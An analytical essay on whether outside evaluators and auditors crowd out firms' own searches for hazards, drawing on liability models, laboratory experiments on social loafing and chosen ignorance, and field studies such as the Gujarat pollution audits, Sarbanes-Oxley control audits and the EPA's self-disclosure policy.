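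1. A firm does not search because it would lose more by finding a hazard than by leaving it undiscovered. In the toy maker's model, G is greater than D.
2. The evaluator is fairly likely to find the hazard whether or not the firm has looked.
3. The firm loses more if the evaluator finds the hazard first than if it finds the hazard itself, so F is greater than G.
4. Therefore, if the evaluator is good enough, the firm does better to search.

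Suppose D is only $100,000, because few victims could trace their illnesses to the toy. G is $150,000, F is $300,000, and the chance of a hazard and the cost of searching are the same as for the careful firm earlier. This firm does not search when it works alone, and starts to search only once the laboratory finds more than (G − D)/(F − D), or 25%, of hazards. If the laboratory finds 30%, the firm finds only about 3%, so a weak evaluator does little to overcome wilful ignorance. If the laboratory finds 75%, the firm finds about 27%.

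The third premise is the easiest to doubt. A laboratory may report its findings privately and give the firm time to redesign the toy. If being caught then costs the firm only $120,000, the firm won't search, however good the laboratory is, because waiting for the laboratory to find the hazard is cheaper than searching for it.

An evaluator could also weaken a firm's reason to stay ignorant by publishing evidence that victims can use in court, which raises D. In the example of the slow illnesses, the untested firm expected to pay $8,000 because only one victim in ten could prove the cause. The firm would gain from its own test only if more than five in eight could. Published research that helps a few more victims win their cases would therefore make the firm pay more without giving it a reason to test.

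The effect of outside evaluation also depends on whether the evaluator examines the product or the firm's records. An evaluator that reads the firm's test reports and publishes them has the same effect as compulsory disclosure. In the cheap toy example, this would lower the value of testing from $58,000 to $10,000. An evaluator that reviews a developer's evidence could therefore discourage the developer from collecting it, unless the evaluator also penalises gaps in the evidence.

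### If a clean report is a defence

The opposite argument applies when a firm can use a favourable evaluation to defend itself in court.

1. A firm searches partly because it would have to pay for injuries caused by a hazard that it missed.
2. A clean report lets it avoid some or all of those payments, even if the evaluator missed the hazard too.
3. A firm that hasn't searched can get a clean report as easily as one that has.
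4. Therefore, the firm searches less than it would if the same evaluator's report gave it no protection.

If the report removes a share s of the loss from a missed hazard, the firm's search in the toy maker's model becomes

x = q[(1 − y)(1 − s)D + yF − G]/c.

With F and G at zero, the careful firm found 80% of hazards alone and 56% alongside a laboratory that found 30%. If a clean report removes half of D, the firm finds only 28%, and both parties miss half of all hazards. If it removes all of D, the firm stops searching and 70% of hazards are missed, compared with 20% when the firm worked alone. The shield matters less for the careless firm, which already had little to lose from missed hazards. With the same laboratory, a full shield lowers the share of hazards this firm finds from 22% to 15%.

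A full shield can also lead the firm to search for the wrong hazards, because it still gains only from finding those that the laboratory would otherwise catch. If the laboratory tests only for lead, the firm has good reason to check the lead in its paint before sending samples but no reason to check the hinges.

Real shields would rarely be this strong. A legal defence does not bring back lost customers or pay for a recall, so part of D remains. The third premise is also not always true. If the evaluator requires thorough tests by the firm before issuing a clean report, the firm must search to earn its protection. Poggi and Strulovici's schedule of penalties similarly gives more protection to firms that have better evidence of their own. Tying protection to a firm's own testing would also address Wagner's complaint that even an exemplary testing programme gives a firm no reliable protection.

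A natural condition to attach to a shield is that a firm loses its protection if it withheld a known hazard from the evaluator. This discourages concealment, but on its own it makes not testing safer for the firm than testing, because a firm that never tested has nothing to withhold. To prevent this, the firm would also have to lose its protection if it skipped tests that a reasonable firm would have run.

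### Should approval protect drug makers?

Lawyers have long argued about whether people should be able to sue a drug maker over a drug that regulators have approved. American law treats drugs and medical devices differently. In 2008, the US Supreme Court ruled that premarket approval of a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) blocks most state-law suits over the device's safety. In 2009, the court ruled in favour of Diana Levine, who lost part of an arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug, even though the FDA had approved the drug's label.

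In the device case, the court reasoned that a jury sees the patient a design injured but not the patients it helped. The FDA considers both. On this view, letting juries overrule the agency could keep useful products off the market or make them more expensive. This argument is about the tradeoff between safety and availability, and it can be correct even if a liability shield makes firms search less for hazards.

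The majority in Levine's case emphasised that the FDA has limited resources for monitoring drugs already on sale, and that manufacturers know more about their own drugs, especially as new risks emerge. Lawsuits can uncover hidden hazards and give manufacturers a reason to report them promptly. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* argues more generally that it is usually best to use regulation and liability together, because regulators lack knowledge about risks, while firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay the damages.

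A shield would probably do less harm to the search for hazards before approval than after it. Drug makers must supply evidence of safety to get approval, so they cannot leave the whole search to the FDA, and the third premise of the argument about clean reports is mostly false. After approval, the maker has its protection and, although it must still monitor the drug by law, it has less reason to do more than the law requires. Rare and slow-acting side effects are most likely to appear during this period. Lawmakers who want to protect approved drugs could limit the shield to hazards that the required trials could detect and leave the maker liable for the others.

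## Laboratory experiments on shared checking and chosen ignorance

The models so far assume that firms calculate the most profitable amount of searching and then do that much. Laboratory experiments can show how people behave when somebody else is checking the same work. A researcher can give two groups the same task and tell only one of them about a second checker, so any difference too large to be chance comes from that knowledge. But most participants are students working for an hour or two, with no product budget, no customers to lose and no lawyer advising them not to investigate. The results are therefore a better guide to the testers inside a firm than to the firm itself, and to the direction of a response than to its size. Evidence about firms has to come from trials with real companies, such as the one that changed how Indian factories' auditors were chosen and paid.

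### Two people, one task

Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a task as part of a team than they would alone. In the early experiments, people clapped or pulled on a rope. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin have since looked for social loafing in inspection, which is closer to a search for hazards.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The participants had to order chemicals, change the coolant and check an automatic system's diagnoses. Some believed they were checking the diagnoses alone. Others believed that the person at the next desk was checking the same ones, and that only the pair's joint result would count. On average, participants who thought they were working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and those who thought they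 had a partner fully checked 85.

People in the experiment cut back a little over half as much as Cheng's model of team members who watch for errors predicts. In the model, with the quadratic cost used earlier, a checker who would cover 78% of cases alone covers only 44% when an equally able colleague shares the job, and the pair misses 32%, compared with 22% for one person. In the experiment, people with a partner still covered 59%, and the pairs left only 13% unchecked, which is less than one person working alone.

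Cymek and colleagues are more pessimistic, because the pairs' advantage was too small to be statistically significant. But an experiment this small could easily miss a real advantage. It also measured how much participants checked, not how many errors they found, since the automatic system never made a mistake. Participants received €15 or course credit no matter how much they checked, so the experiment tests their sense of responsibility more than their response to incentives.

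Domeinski and colleagues (2007) had already found, in a similar simulated plant, that people check less when they have a partner. Operators who worked alone checked nearly everything, so a pair had little room to do better.

Loafing seems to depend on whether anyone will know who did what. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, told some pairs that the researchers would track each member's checking and report it back to them. These people checked more than those who expected no such feedback. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two further experiments. People who expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and their pairs did no better than one person. People who expected individual feedback did about as well as people working alone, so their pairs found more failures.

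A scheme that publishes a single verdict on a product's safety resembles the team result in the experiments. A scheme that publishes which hazards the developer found, and which only the evaluator found, is closer to individual feedback. The laboratory feedback carried no fine, so the toy maker's model would treat it as a very small loss if caught. Such feedback would be an inexpensive remedy if it worked on firms, but a student may care more about a psychologist's opinion than a testing department cares about a line in a report.

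### Looking without seeing

People can also search for just as long and find less. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students inspect 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board each student uncovered and how long it took. One group worked alone. The other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with the defects marked in red, though the researchers had supplied the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but five defects in the last quarter were unmarked.

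Both groups uncovered about 90% of each board, took equally long and said they had tried hard. But the students working alone found an average of 4.2 of the five defects, compared with 3.3 for those working after the robot. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group kept moving the mouse as usual but paid less attention to what it uncovered.

This makes a developer's search effort hard to monitor. Staff hours and tests are easy to count, but both could stay the same while the developer finds fewer hazards. The toy maker's model avoids this problem only because it defines effort as the chance of finding a hazard, which nobody can observe directly.

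However, the evidence is thin. The comparison rests on five defects, and the reported p-value of 0.029 (the chance of a gap at least this large if the robot made no difference) appears to include only gaps in the predicted direction. Including both directions would give about 0.07.

Another possible explanation is that the students working after the robot grew less alert because they had nothing left to find, whatever they thought of the robot. They had seen 240 images without a single unmarked defect, and in baggage and cancer screening, people who rarely find a target tend to miss the few that are there. Airports counter this by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images. If this explanation is right, telling testers that they are still responsible may not help much.

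A very good first checker can make the second one careless, and the two can still miss far fewer defects than one person working alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. A student who accepted its marks and found 3.3 of the other five would miss 1.7 defects in the whole session, compared with 0.8 for a student who stayed as attentive as someone working alone. Students who worked alone missed about a fifth of all defects, or roughly 19.

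Working beside a machine does not always reduce how much people get done. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls, either alone or with a human or robot partner. Output was the same in all three conditions, although people with a robot partner tended to report trying less. In *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues call it "algorithmic loafing" when people follow an AI system's recommendations without thinking about them. The circuit-board students show that people can also get worse at finding what the machine has not marked.

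### When a second checker raises effort

The person in the circuit-board experiment checked second, whereas a developer usually checks first and may have to show its results to the evaluator. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) compared checking first with checking second, using simulated breast scans in which people searched for a rare letter E.

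In the first experiment, with 60 people, neither member of a pair saw the other's marks, and nobody loafed. A person alone found 40% of the targets and a pair found 71%, slightly more than the 64% that two people searching alone would find between them if their misses were independent.

In the second experiment, with 57 people, the first inspector knew that a colleague would see the marks. First inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 7.0 for second inspectors. They also found 48% of the targets, against 39% for people working alone. Cymek suggests that first inspectors took longer because they expected the second to judge their work. The toy maker's model attributes this effect to the loss if caught, which here was only a little embarrassment in front of a stranger. But only the difference in time between first and second inspectors was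 statistically significant. The extra time compared with working alone just missed significance (p = 0.072), and the extra targets could easily be due to chance.

In one experiment, second inspectors did not search significantly less than people working alone. They had cut back considerably in an earlier experiment by Cymek, who suggests that the difference may be due to the other tasks they had to do at the same time. Since a firm's testers usually have other work waiting, the earlier experiment may better predict their behavior. Pairs outperformed people working alone in both experiments.

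The second person's effort also depends on how good the first person seems. Cymek describes an experiment in which people proofread a document that someone else had already checked. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader was highly reliable, but not if the first reader was less reliable. In another experiment, some participants heard that their partner was a highly experienced materials inspector, but then saw that this partner caught only 66% of flaws. They found as many flaws as participants who had heard nothing about their partner. An evaluator's inflated reputation may therefore do less harm than the toy maker's model suggests, if the developer can see what the evaluator misses.

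People sometimes try harder with a weak partner than they would alone, which psychologists call social compensation. The toy maker would never do this out of self-interest, because a laboratory that finds nothing leaves the toy maker with the same reasons to search that it would have alone. People who feel responsible for a joint result may try harder anyway.

### Searching when someone else decides

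In the inspection experiments, no participant could overrule another. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model of a boss and a subordinate into a card game for volunteers, mainly students in Zurich. The game has 35 cards face down. One is the boss's favourite and gives her 40 points, another is the subordinate's favourite and gives him 40, and the rest are worth nothing. Each player also gets 20 or 35 points from the other's favourite, depending on the version. One more card lies face up and gives each player 10 points.

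Before either player searches, the boss decides whether to keep the right to choose the card or give it to the subordinate. Each player then privately chooses a search effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of seeing what every card is worth. The cost of searching rises with the square of the effort. The players play ten rounds, with partners reassigned at random.

The table shows how hard subordinates searched when the boss kept the decision. The prediction assumes that both players care only about points and correctly anticipate each other. The next-to-last column gives the effort that would have earned subordinates the most if the boss had searched as hard as they expected.

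| Boss's points from subordinate's favourite | Subordinate's points from boss's favourite | Predicted effort | Average effort | Best effort given expectations | Share who did not search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 25 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 39% |
| 20 | 20 | 25 | 14.3 | 19.8 | 49% |
| 35 | 35 | 35 | 26.5 | 24.6 | 29% |
| 35 | 20 | 35 | 17.3 | 18.4 | 50% |

Subordinates searched less than the theory predicts in every version, partly because they expected the boss to search harder than predicted. On average, bosses did. Given those expectations, the average subordinate's effort was close to the most profitable level, except when each player's favourite earned the other player only 20 points.

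The averages combine people who did not search at all with people who searched more than was profitable. Not searching was almost always a mistake. An effort of 5 cost only 0.06 points and was worth about 0.7 points on average if the boss's effort was 55. Confusion does not seem to explain the failure to search, because the people who refused to search as subordinates searched at least as hard as the others when they had the final say.

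More subordinates gave up when the boss's favourite paid them only 20 points. In theory, this payment should not directly affect their effort, because they receive it only when their own search makes no difference. Some people apparently stop trying when they expect to be overruled and to lose a lot as a result. The toy maker's loss if caught is different, because the firm can avoid it by finding the hazard first. Like these subordinates, a developer may see little point in running its own tests if it expects the evaluator to block its product whatever the results.

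Crowding out in the narrow sense, where subordinates work less because they expect the boss to work more, was weak. When subordinates expected 10 more points of effort from the boss, they cut their own by 1.6 points, compared with the 6 that the theory predicts. Losing the final say had a much larger effect. Subordinates with the right to decide chose efforts of 59 to 68, above the predicted 45 to 55. Taking that right away reduced their effort by an average of 45 points across the four versions, more than twice the predicted 20.

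If developers behaved like these subordinates, an evaluator's veto would discourage them from searching far more than its skill at testing would. But the subordinates were looking for something they wanted, and a developer that already has a product to sell may instead search less when it has the final say. The dislike of doing work that somebody else can set aside may still apply to developers. Fehr and colleagues attribute much of the subordinates' behaviour to a wish to avoid regret, since a subordinate who has paid to learn which card is best and is then overruled will regret paying.

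Bosses also disliked being overruled. In the versions of the experiment where they would have earned more by handing over the decision, they did so only 36% to 43% of the time. An evaluator with a veto may be similarly reluctant to give it up, even where the developer would then search harder.

The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. In *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), Camerer, Dreber and colleagues reran 18 experiments, including this one, and 11 again gave a significant effect in the original direction. The effects in the reruns were on average 66% as large as the originals, according to Retraction Watch's *More than half of top-tier economics papers are replicable, study finds* (2016).

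An overseer can also keep someone searching by choosing to know less. In an experiment by Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens, *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes*, a worker could gather information about investment projects, and a manager decided which to carry out. Monitoring the worker could help the manager make better use of what the worker had learned, but it also gave the worker less reason to learn it. As their theory predicted, the best amount of monitoring did not simply rise or fall as the worker's and manager's interests became more aligned. An evaluator deciding whether to demand every draft result from a developer faces a similar choice.

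### Choosing not to look

The searchers in these experiments had no reason to fear what they might find. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) studied people who might prefer not to know. Each participant chose between $6 and $5. Taking $6 left a stranger with $1, while taking $5 gave the stranger $5 too. When participants could see these payoffs, 74% took the $5.

In another version, the stranger's two payments might have been swapped, in which case taking $6 was best for both the participant and the stranger. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% did not click. Among those for whom the payments had not been swapped, only 38% took the $5.

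Firms in the liability models avoid knowledge because a court or a customer may use it against them. These participants faced neither, and the information was free. Not knowing let them take the extra dollar without deciding to hurt anyone. People may therefore have a reason to avoid knowledge that no change in the law would remove. A toy designer who suspects a hinge is weak may put off testing it because a bad result would force them to choose between speaking up and keeping quiet.

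The original groups were small, but the pattern has held up. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled experiments of this kind with more than 6,500 participants. On average, 40% avoided easily available information about the consequences of their choices. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could decide whether to learn the consequences than when the researchers told them.

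A developer that has just received an evaluator's report is much like the participants who were told, so the pooled result gives some reason to think that outside findings lead to better decisions. It is weaker evidence about whether the developer would search for hazards itself beforehand. The standard game has no outsider who might later reveal what the participant chose not to learn. Adding one, and varying how likely the outsider is to find out, would directly test whether an evaluator makes ignorance less attractive.

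## Field studies and case histories from audited industries

Researchers can rarely watch a real firm search for hazards, so they usually have to infer how hard it looked from what comes afterwards, such as a factory's pollution, a company's accounts or the violations it reports. Firms also choose much of the scrutiny they receive. A firm that hires a strict auditor may already have been careful, so comparing it with other firms can mislead.

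### Honest auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors since 1996. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They randomly selected about half of 473 plants around the state's two largest cities, assigned an auditor to each selected plant and paid the auditors from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a fifth of these auditors' readings, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

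The old system was close to worthless. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors probably skipped many of the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles (dust, soot and droplets in the air). When the engineers took their own readings, 59% of plants were over the limit. Most of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

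Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings across all pollutants as within the limit. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both arrangements reported more violations under the new one, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, plants with the new arrangement also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary.) Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution showed no clear difference. A few extremely dirty plants under the old arrangement account for part of the overall gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings.

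The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. One test measures how much oxygen waste water will take from a river, and for plants whose waste water got no further treatment elsewhere, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the average reading was 191. A plant at that average could halve its pollution and still be at three times the limit. But it could gain from the cut, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for the worst violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit.

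This fits the toy maker's model, in which a careless firm does more as the evaluator improves. But Duflo and colleagues measured pollution, not search, and pollution could have fallen in several ways. A manager who already knew the plant was breaking the rules may have cleaned it up because the auditor would now report it, without changing how much the plant searched. A manager who did not know may have started taking more measurements. Or the plant may have learned from the auditor's readings, which were now accurate, and stopped taking its own.

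The first explanation seems most likely, since the limits were well known and the plants facing the harshest penalties made the largest cuts. If so, the experiment is good evidence for what Aghion and Tirole call monitoring, in which better checking deters people from breaking a known rule. It is weaker evidence about hazards nobody has identified yet.

The experiment also compared good auditors with bad ones, rather than with no auditors. Before it began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the old reports were unreliable. A plant that knew this had no reason to leave the search for hazards to its auditor, so the old audits had probably displaced very little of the plants' own searching.

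The parts of the new arrangement came as a package, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. But auditors' reported pollution readings jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the package cost about $1,300 a plant and that the benefit from lower pollution was $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

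### Who finds the weaknesses in company accounts

Company accounting provides something closer to a record of a firm's own search for problems. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made the managers of American public companies assess their internal controls every year. Internal controls are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Section 404(b) also requires an independent auditor to test the controls and report on them. The firm and the auditor therefore look for the same weaknesses, although managers are not allowed to rely on the auditor's tests for their own assessment.

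Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, used the files of large audit firms to see who had found each control weakness. Auditors had found about three quarters of the weaknesses that companies had not yet repaired, usually by testing the controls. This may mean that companies were leaving the search to their auditors, but the figure alone does not establish that.

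However, the count leaves out weaknesses that a company found and repaired early. Suppose a company finds 60 weaknesses in a year and repairs 55, and its auditor then finds 15 more. The auditor found 15 of the 20 weaknesses still unrepaired, or three quarters, yet the company found 60 of all 75 weaknesses, or 80%. A company that hardly looked could have the same three-quarters figure. The study also includes no companies without an auditor, so it cannot show how many of the auditors' discoveries the companies would have made themselves.

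Bedard and Graham also found that companies tended to rate weaknesses as less serious than their auditors did. A company may therefore find a weakness and leave it unfixed because it underestimates the danger. An outside opinion might correct that misjudgment, which more searching would not do.

In 2010, Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the outside audit of their internal controls, according to *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. Their managers still have to assess the controls themselves. If auditors displace a lot of internal search, these companies should search harder than they would with an auditor.

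*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, based on a comparison of how much fees rose at exempt and non-exempt companies (freewritings.law, 2018). But some exempt companies reported that their controls worked when they did not. Ge and colleagues estimate that failing to fix these weaknesses reduced the companies' operating performance by $719 million, and that failing to disclose them delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value.

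Much of the $935 million is a transfer between investors, because when bad news comes out late, people who sell shares in the meantime gain at the expense of those who buy them. The $719 million is closer to a real loss, so the two costs should not simply be added together. The $719 million alone is almost twice the saving in fees.

It is also the more informative figure on how well companies search for weaknesses. A company may hide a known weakness from investors, but if the weakness is costing money, the company has good reason to repair it quietly. Weaknesses that stay unrepaired therefore suggest that the company either didn't find them or didn't realise how serious they were. If so, exempt companies were not searching hard enough to make up for the missing auditor.

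There are other explanations. A small company may know about a weakness but be unable to afford another accountant to fix it. Badly run companies may have both weak controls and poor results, without one causing the other. And even if an auditor would have led to more repairs, that may be because the auditor would have found the weaknesses itself, with no change in the company's own search.

The companies in the study were also small and probably had modest testing programmes to begin with. In the toy maker's model, an evaluator helps such firms most. We can't tell from the results whether a large bank with hundreds of internal auditors would search harder if its outside auditor stopped testing controls.

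Spending on internal testing would be a more direct measure, but the figures are hard to obtain. In 2025, GAO found that companies' internal costs of developing, testing and documenting controls were difficult to separate from other expenses, such as software also used for other purposes. Auditors, too, usually include their charges for this work in one overall audit fee.

The effect may also change with time. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Iliev (2010) found that complying with Section 404(b) was expensive at first, but supporters of the rule expected costs to fall and audits to improve with experience. After ten years with the same auditor, a company has had time to learn what the auditor checks. It could then repair problems earlier or stop checking for the problems the auditor looks for, so results from the first few years may be a poor guide to either response.

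### What firms report about themselves

Some searches are too large for an outsider. Occidental Petroleum had to check 140,000 points for leaks at its Texas facilities, and the checks produced between 4 and 7 million readings. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) use this example in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* to explain why environmental regulators need firms to inspect themselves. Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has encouraged self-inspection with its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for firms that find, report and correct their own violations.

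The EPA presented the number of firms reporting violations as proof of success. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations reported under the policy with those the EPA found through its ordinary enforcement between 1994 and 1999. Failures to report something or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations firms reported, but only 17% of those the EPA found. The average fine, before any reduction for reporting, was $5,674 for a violation reported under the policy and $17,800 for one in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases. In one case the agency publicised, 511 of the telephone company GTE's 600 violations were failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

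Firms may have looked mainly for missing paperwork, which is probably easier to find than a leak. But they may also have searched for leaks and repaired them without reporting them. Private citizens can sue over some violations, and Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that a firm is more likely to be sued this way if it reports an illegal emission than if it reports a missing form. Nobody knows how many self-audits firms carried out without telling the EPA, so it is impossible to tell from the reports how hard firms searched.

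The way the policy reduces fines could produce the same pattern. The EPA can waive the punitive part of a fine, but not the part that recovers what the firm saved by breaking the rule. Suppose the full fine is $100,000 and the EPA has a 10% chance of discovering the violation on its own. A firm that keeps quiet expects to pay $10,000, so it gains by reporting only if the EPA would waive more than $90,000. A firm saves little by failing to file a form, so the waiver may cover nearly the whole fine. GTE avoided $2.38 million in fines and paid $52,264, about 2% of the total. A factory that has put off buying expensive filters could still owe a large sum after reporting itself.

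Pfaff and Sanchirico also raise the possibility that a firm might report hundreds of trivial violations to satisfy the regulator and make a full inspection less likely. They found no official policy of rewarding such reports with fewer inspections, and their conversations with EPA staff were inconclusive.

If inspections encourage firms to search, heavily inspected firms might report more violations. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compares 551 companies that reported violations under the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that did not use it but were caught breaking an environmental law. It finds no evidence that inspections and enforcement increased use of the policy, and concludes that regulators can do relatively little to encourage firms to police themselves.

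That conclusion seems too strong because of how the study chose its comparison group. Companies entered the group only if somebody had discovered a violation, and frequent inspections make discovery more likely. The group may therefore contain unusually many heavily inspected companies, which would make inspections look less effective at encouraging reports than they were. The study also counts reports to the EPA, so it would miss a company that responded to an inspection by searching harder and fixing what it found without reporting it.

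### What happened after firms came forward

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that firms that disclosed their own violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Regulators shifted enforcement away from these firms, treating the disclosures as a sign of effective self-monitoring.

So the regulator searched less when a firm appeared to be doing its own searching, much as CPSC asks for fewer outside tests from toy makers that test their own production. This could have encouraged the firms to relax, since they were less likely to be caught, but on average their performance improved. They may have had strong reasons of their own to avoid pollution. They may even have searched harder because inspectors were doing less, but the study did not measure how hard they searched.

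The effect varied greatly between firms. In a 2008 version of the paper, Toffel and Short studied the policy alongside the Clean Air Act. They found evidence that facilities with clean records had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution if they committed to policing themselves, but found no such improvement at facilities with a history of violations. Regulators seem to have recognised the difference, because they gave the facilities with clean records what the paper calls an "inspection holiday" and did not significantly reduce their scrutiny of the others.

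An inspection holiday can make a firm's compliance record look better than it is. If each inspection uncovers one violation, a facility inspected twice a year instead of four times will appear to have halved its violations without changing anything. Fewer inspections less readily explain the decline in toxic releases, provided that the facilities recorded their releases as carefully as before.

A more serious difficulty is that the firms volunteered. A company that has just appointed a better environmental manager may report old violations and also reduce its pollution, and it might have reduced it just as much without the policy. This matters less for Toffel and Short's question of whether regulators can use a self-report to identify firms that deserve less attention, because a report can be a reliable sign of improvement without causing it.

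A report helps distinguish good firms from bad ones only if bad firms find it harder to make. Toffel and Short argue that many voluntary programmes fail this test because joining costs almost nothing, whereas admitting a violation is costly. The GTE case suggests that some admissions also cost little. An evaluator that relaxes its scrutiny whenever a developer reports a few minor hazards could therefore reward developers that have not looked for serious ones. Toffel and Short's results suggest checking the developer's past record as well.

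### Cases without a comparison group

The cases below are weaker evidence than the studies above because they have no comparison group, several things changed at once, and some accounts come from people with a reason to call the change a success.

A bank selling bonds backed by mortgages pays a rating agency to judge how likely the bonds are to default. Before the 2008 financial crisis, many investors bought such bonds because they were rated AAA, the top rating, and did little analysis of the mortgages themselves. In its 2011 report, the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded.

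Officials responded as though the ratings had crowded out investors' own checks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. The same year, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, published principles urging banks and investors to make their own credit assessments instead of relying mechanically on ratings. These reforms show what officials believed had gone wrong, but officials had no figures for how much analysis investors would have done without the rating agencies.

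Another explanation is that regulators often let banks hold less capital against highly rated bonds, so a bank could gain from buying an AAA bond whatever its own analysts thought of it. The ratings may also have been biased because the sellers paid for them. Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex mortgage-related securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients. More careful investors might have made the same mistakes, since many people outside the agencies also failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices.

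The comparison with a developer is also loose, because the investors were buyers and the developers were the banks that assembled the bonds. The case illustrates how buyers can come to rely on an evaluator, which is a separate question from whether the banks examined their mortgages less carefully because an agency would rate the bonds.

Yahoo used to have a separate team test software after engineers had written it. In 2015, IEEE Spectrum's *Yahoo's Engineers Move to Coding Without a Net* reported that the company had stopped using this team as a final check. Executives said that engineers then made fewer errors because they could no longer count on somebody else to catch them.

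The toy maker's model also predicts that engineers would check more without testers, as long as an error is worse for them when it reaches users than when a tester catches it. But users would see fewer errors only if this extra checking caught more errors than the testers had been catching.

The reported drop in errors after Yahoo removed its testers has at least two possible explanations besides more careful engineers. First, Yahoo also began releasing software continuously and automated many of the checks that people had done by hand. Better tools could have reduced errors, and small, frequent releases make faults easier to trace. Second, with fewer people looking for errors, Yahoo may have recorded fewer of them even if its software was no better. The testers were also Yahoo employees, so the case is more about how a developer divides work internally than about outside evaluation.

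W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War, gave a similar warning decades earlier. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he told companies to stop depending on inspection for quality and to improve how they made their products instead. He also argued that two inspectors checking the same items can be less reliable than one, because each relies on the other. This resembles the result Cheng derived for teams that look for errors, though Deming based his argument on experience in industry rather than a controlled comparison.

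Most of Deming's advice would be sound even if inspectors never relaxed. Inspection at the end of the production line comes too late to prevent defects, and by then the factory has already paid for the materials and labour. Companies that followed him usually changed their training, machinery and suppliers too, so better products do not prove that less inspection made workers more careful.

Deming supported inspection in some cases. For a stable production process, he compared the cost of inspecting one part with the cost of letting a bad part through. If inspection costs $1 per part and a bad part costs $50 later, the factory should inspect every part when more than 2% are bad, and none when fewer are. This calculation treats the share of bad parts as fixed. If inspection also makes the production staff less careful, that share will rise, and the factory has to count the extra bad parts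 as a cost of inspecting.

### What a clean test needs

None of the studies above combines a measure of the developer's own search with a change in outside evaluation that the developer did not choose. Researchers need both to find out how outside evaluation affects the search.

| Study | Difference in outside evaluation | Did the firm choose it? | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duflo and colleagues | More honest auditors at about half the plants | No | Accuracy of audits, and pollution |
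| Bedard and Graham | None, as every company had an auditor | Not applicable | Who found each unrepaired weakness |
| Ge and colleagues | No outside audit of controls at small companies | Mostly not, as it depended on size | Audit fees, and the cost of unrepaired and undisclosed weaknesses |
| Pfaff and Sanchirico | None | Not applicable | Types of violation reported, and fines |
| *Corporate self-policing and the environment* | More inspection of some companies than others | Partly, through past behaviour | Whether companies reported violations |
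| Toffel and Short | Less enforcement after firms reported themselves | Yes, indirectly | Compliance and pollution |

A good measure of a firm's own search would include the hazards it found and repaired before the evaluator arrived, which are missing from Bedard and Graham's count. Hours of testing would be easier to collect, but the circuit-board experiment suggests that people can look for just as long and find less. Measurement should also start before the firm sees the evaluator's first report. Otherwise, a firm that has learned from the report where to look could be mistaken for one that is trying harder.

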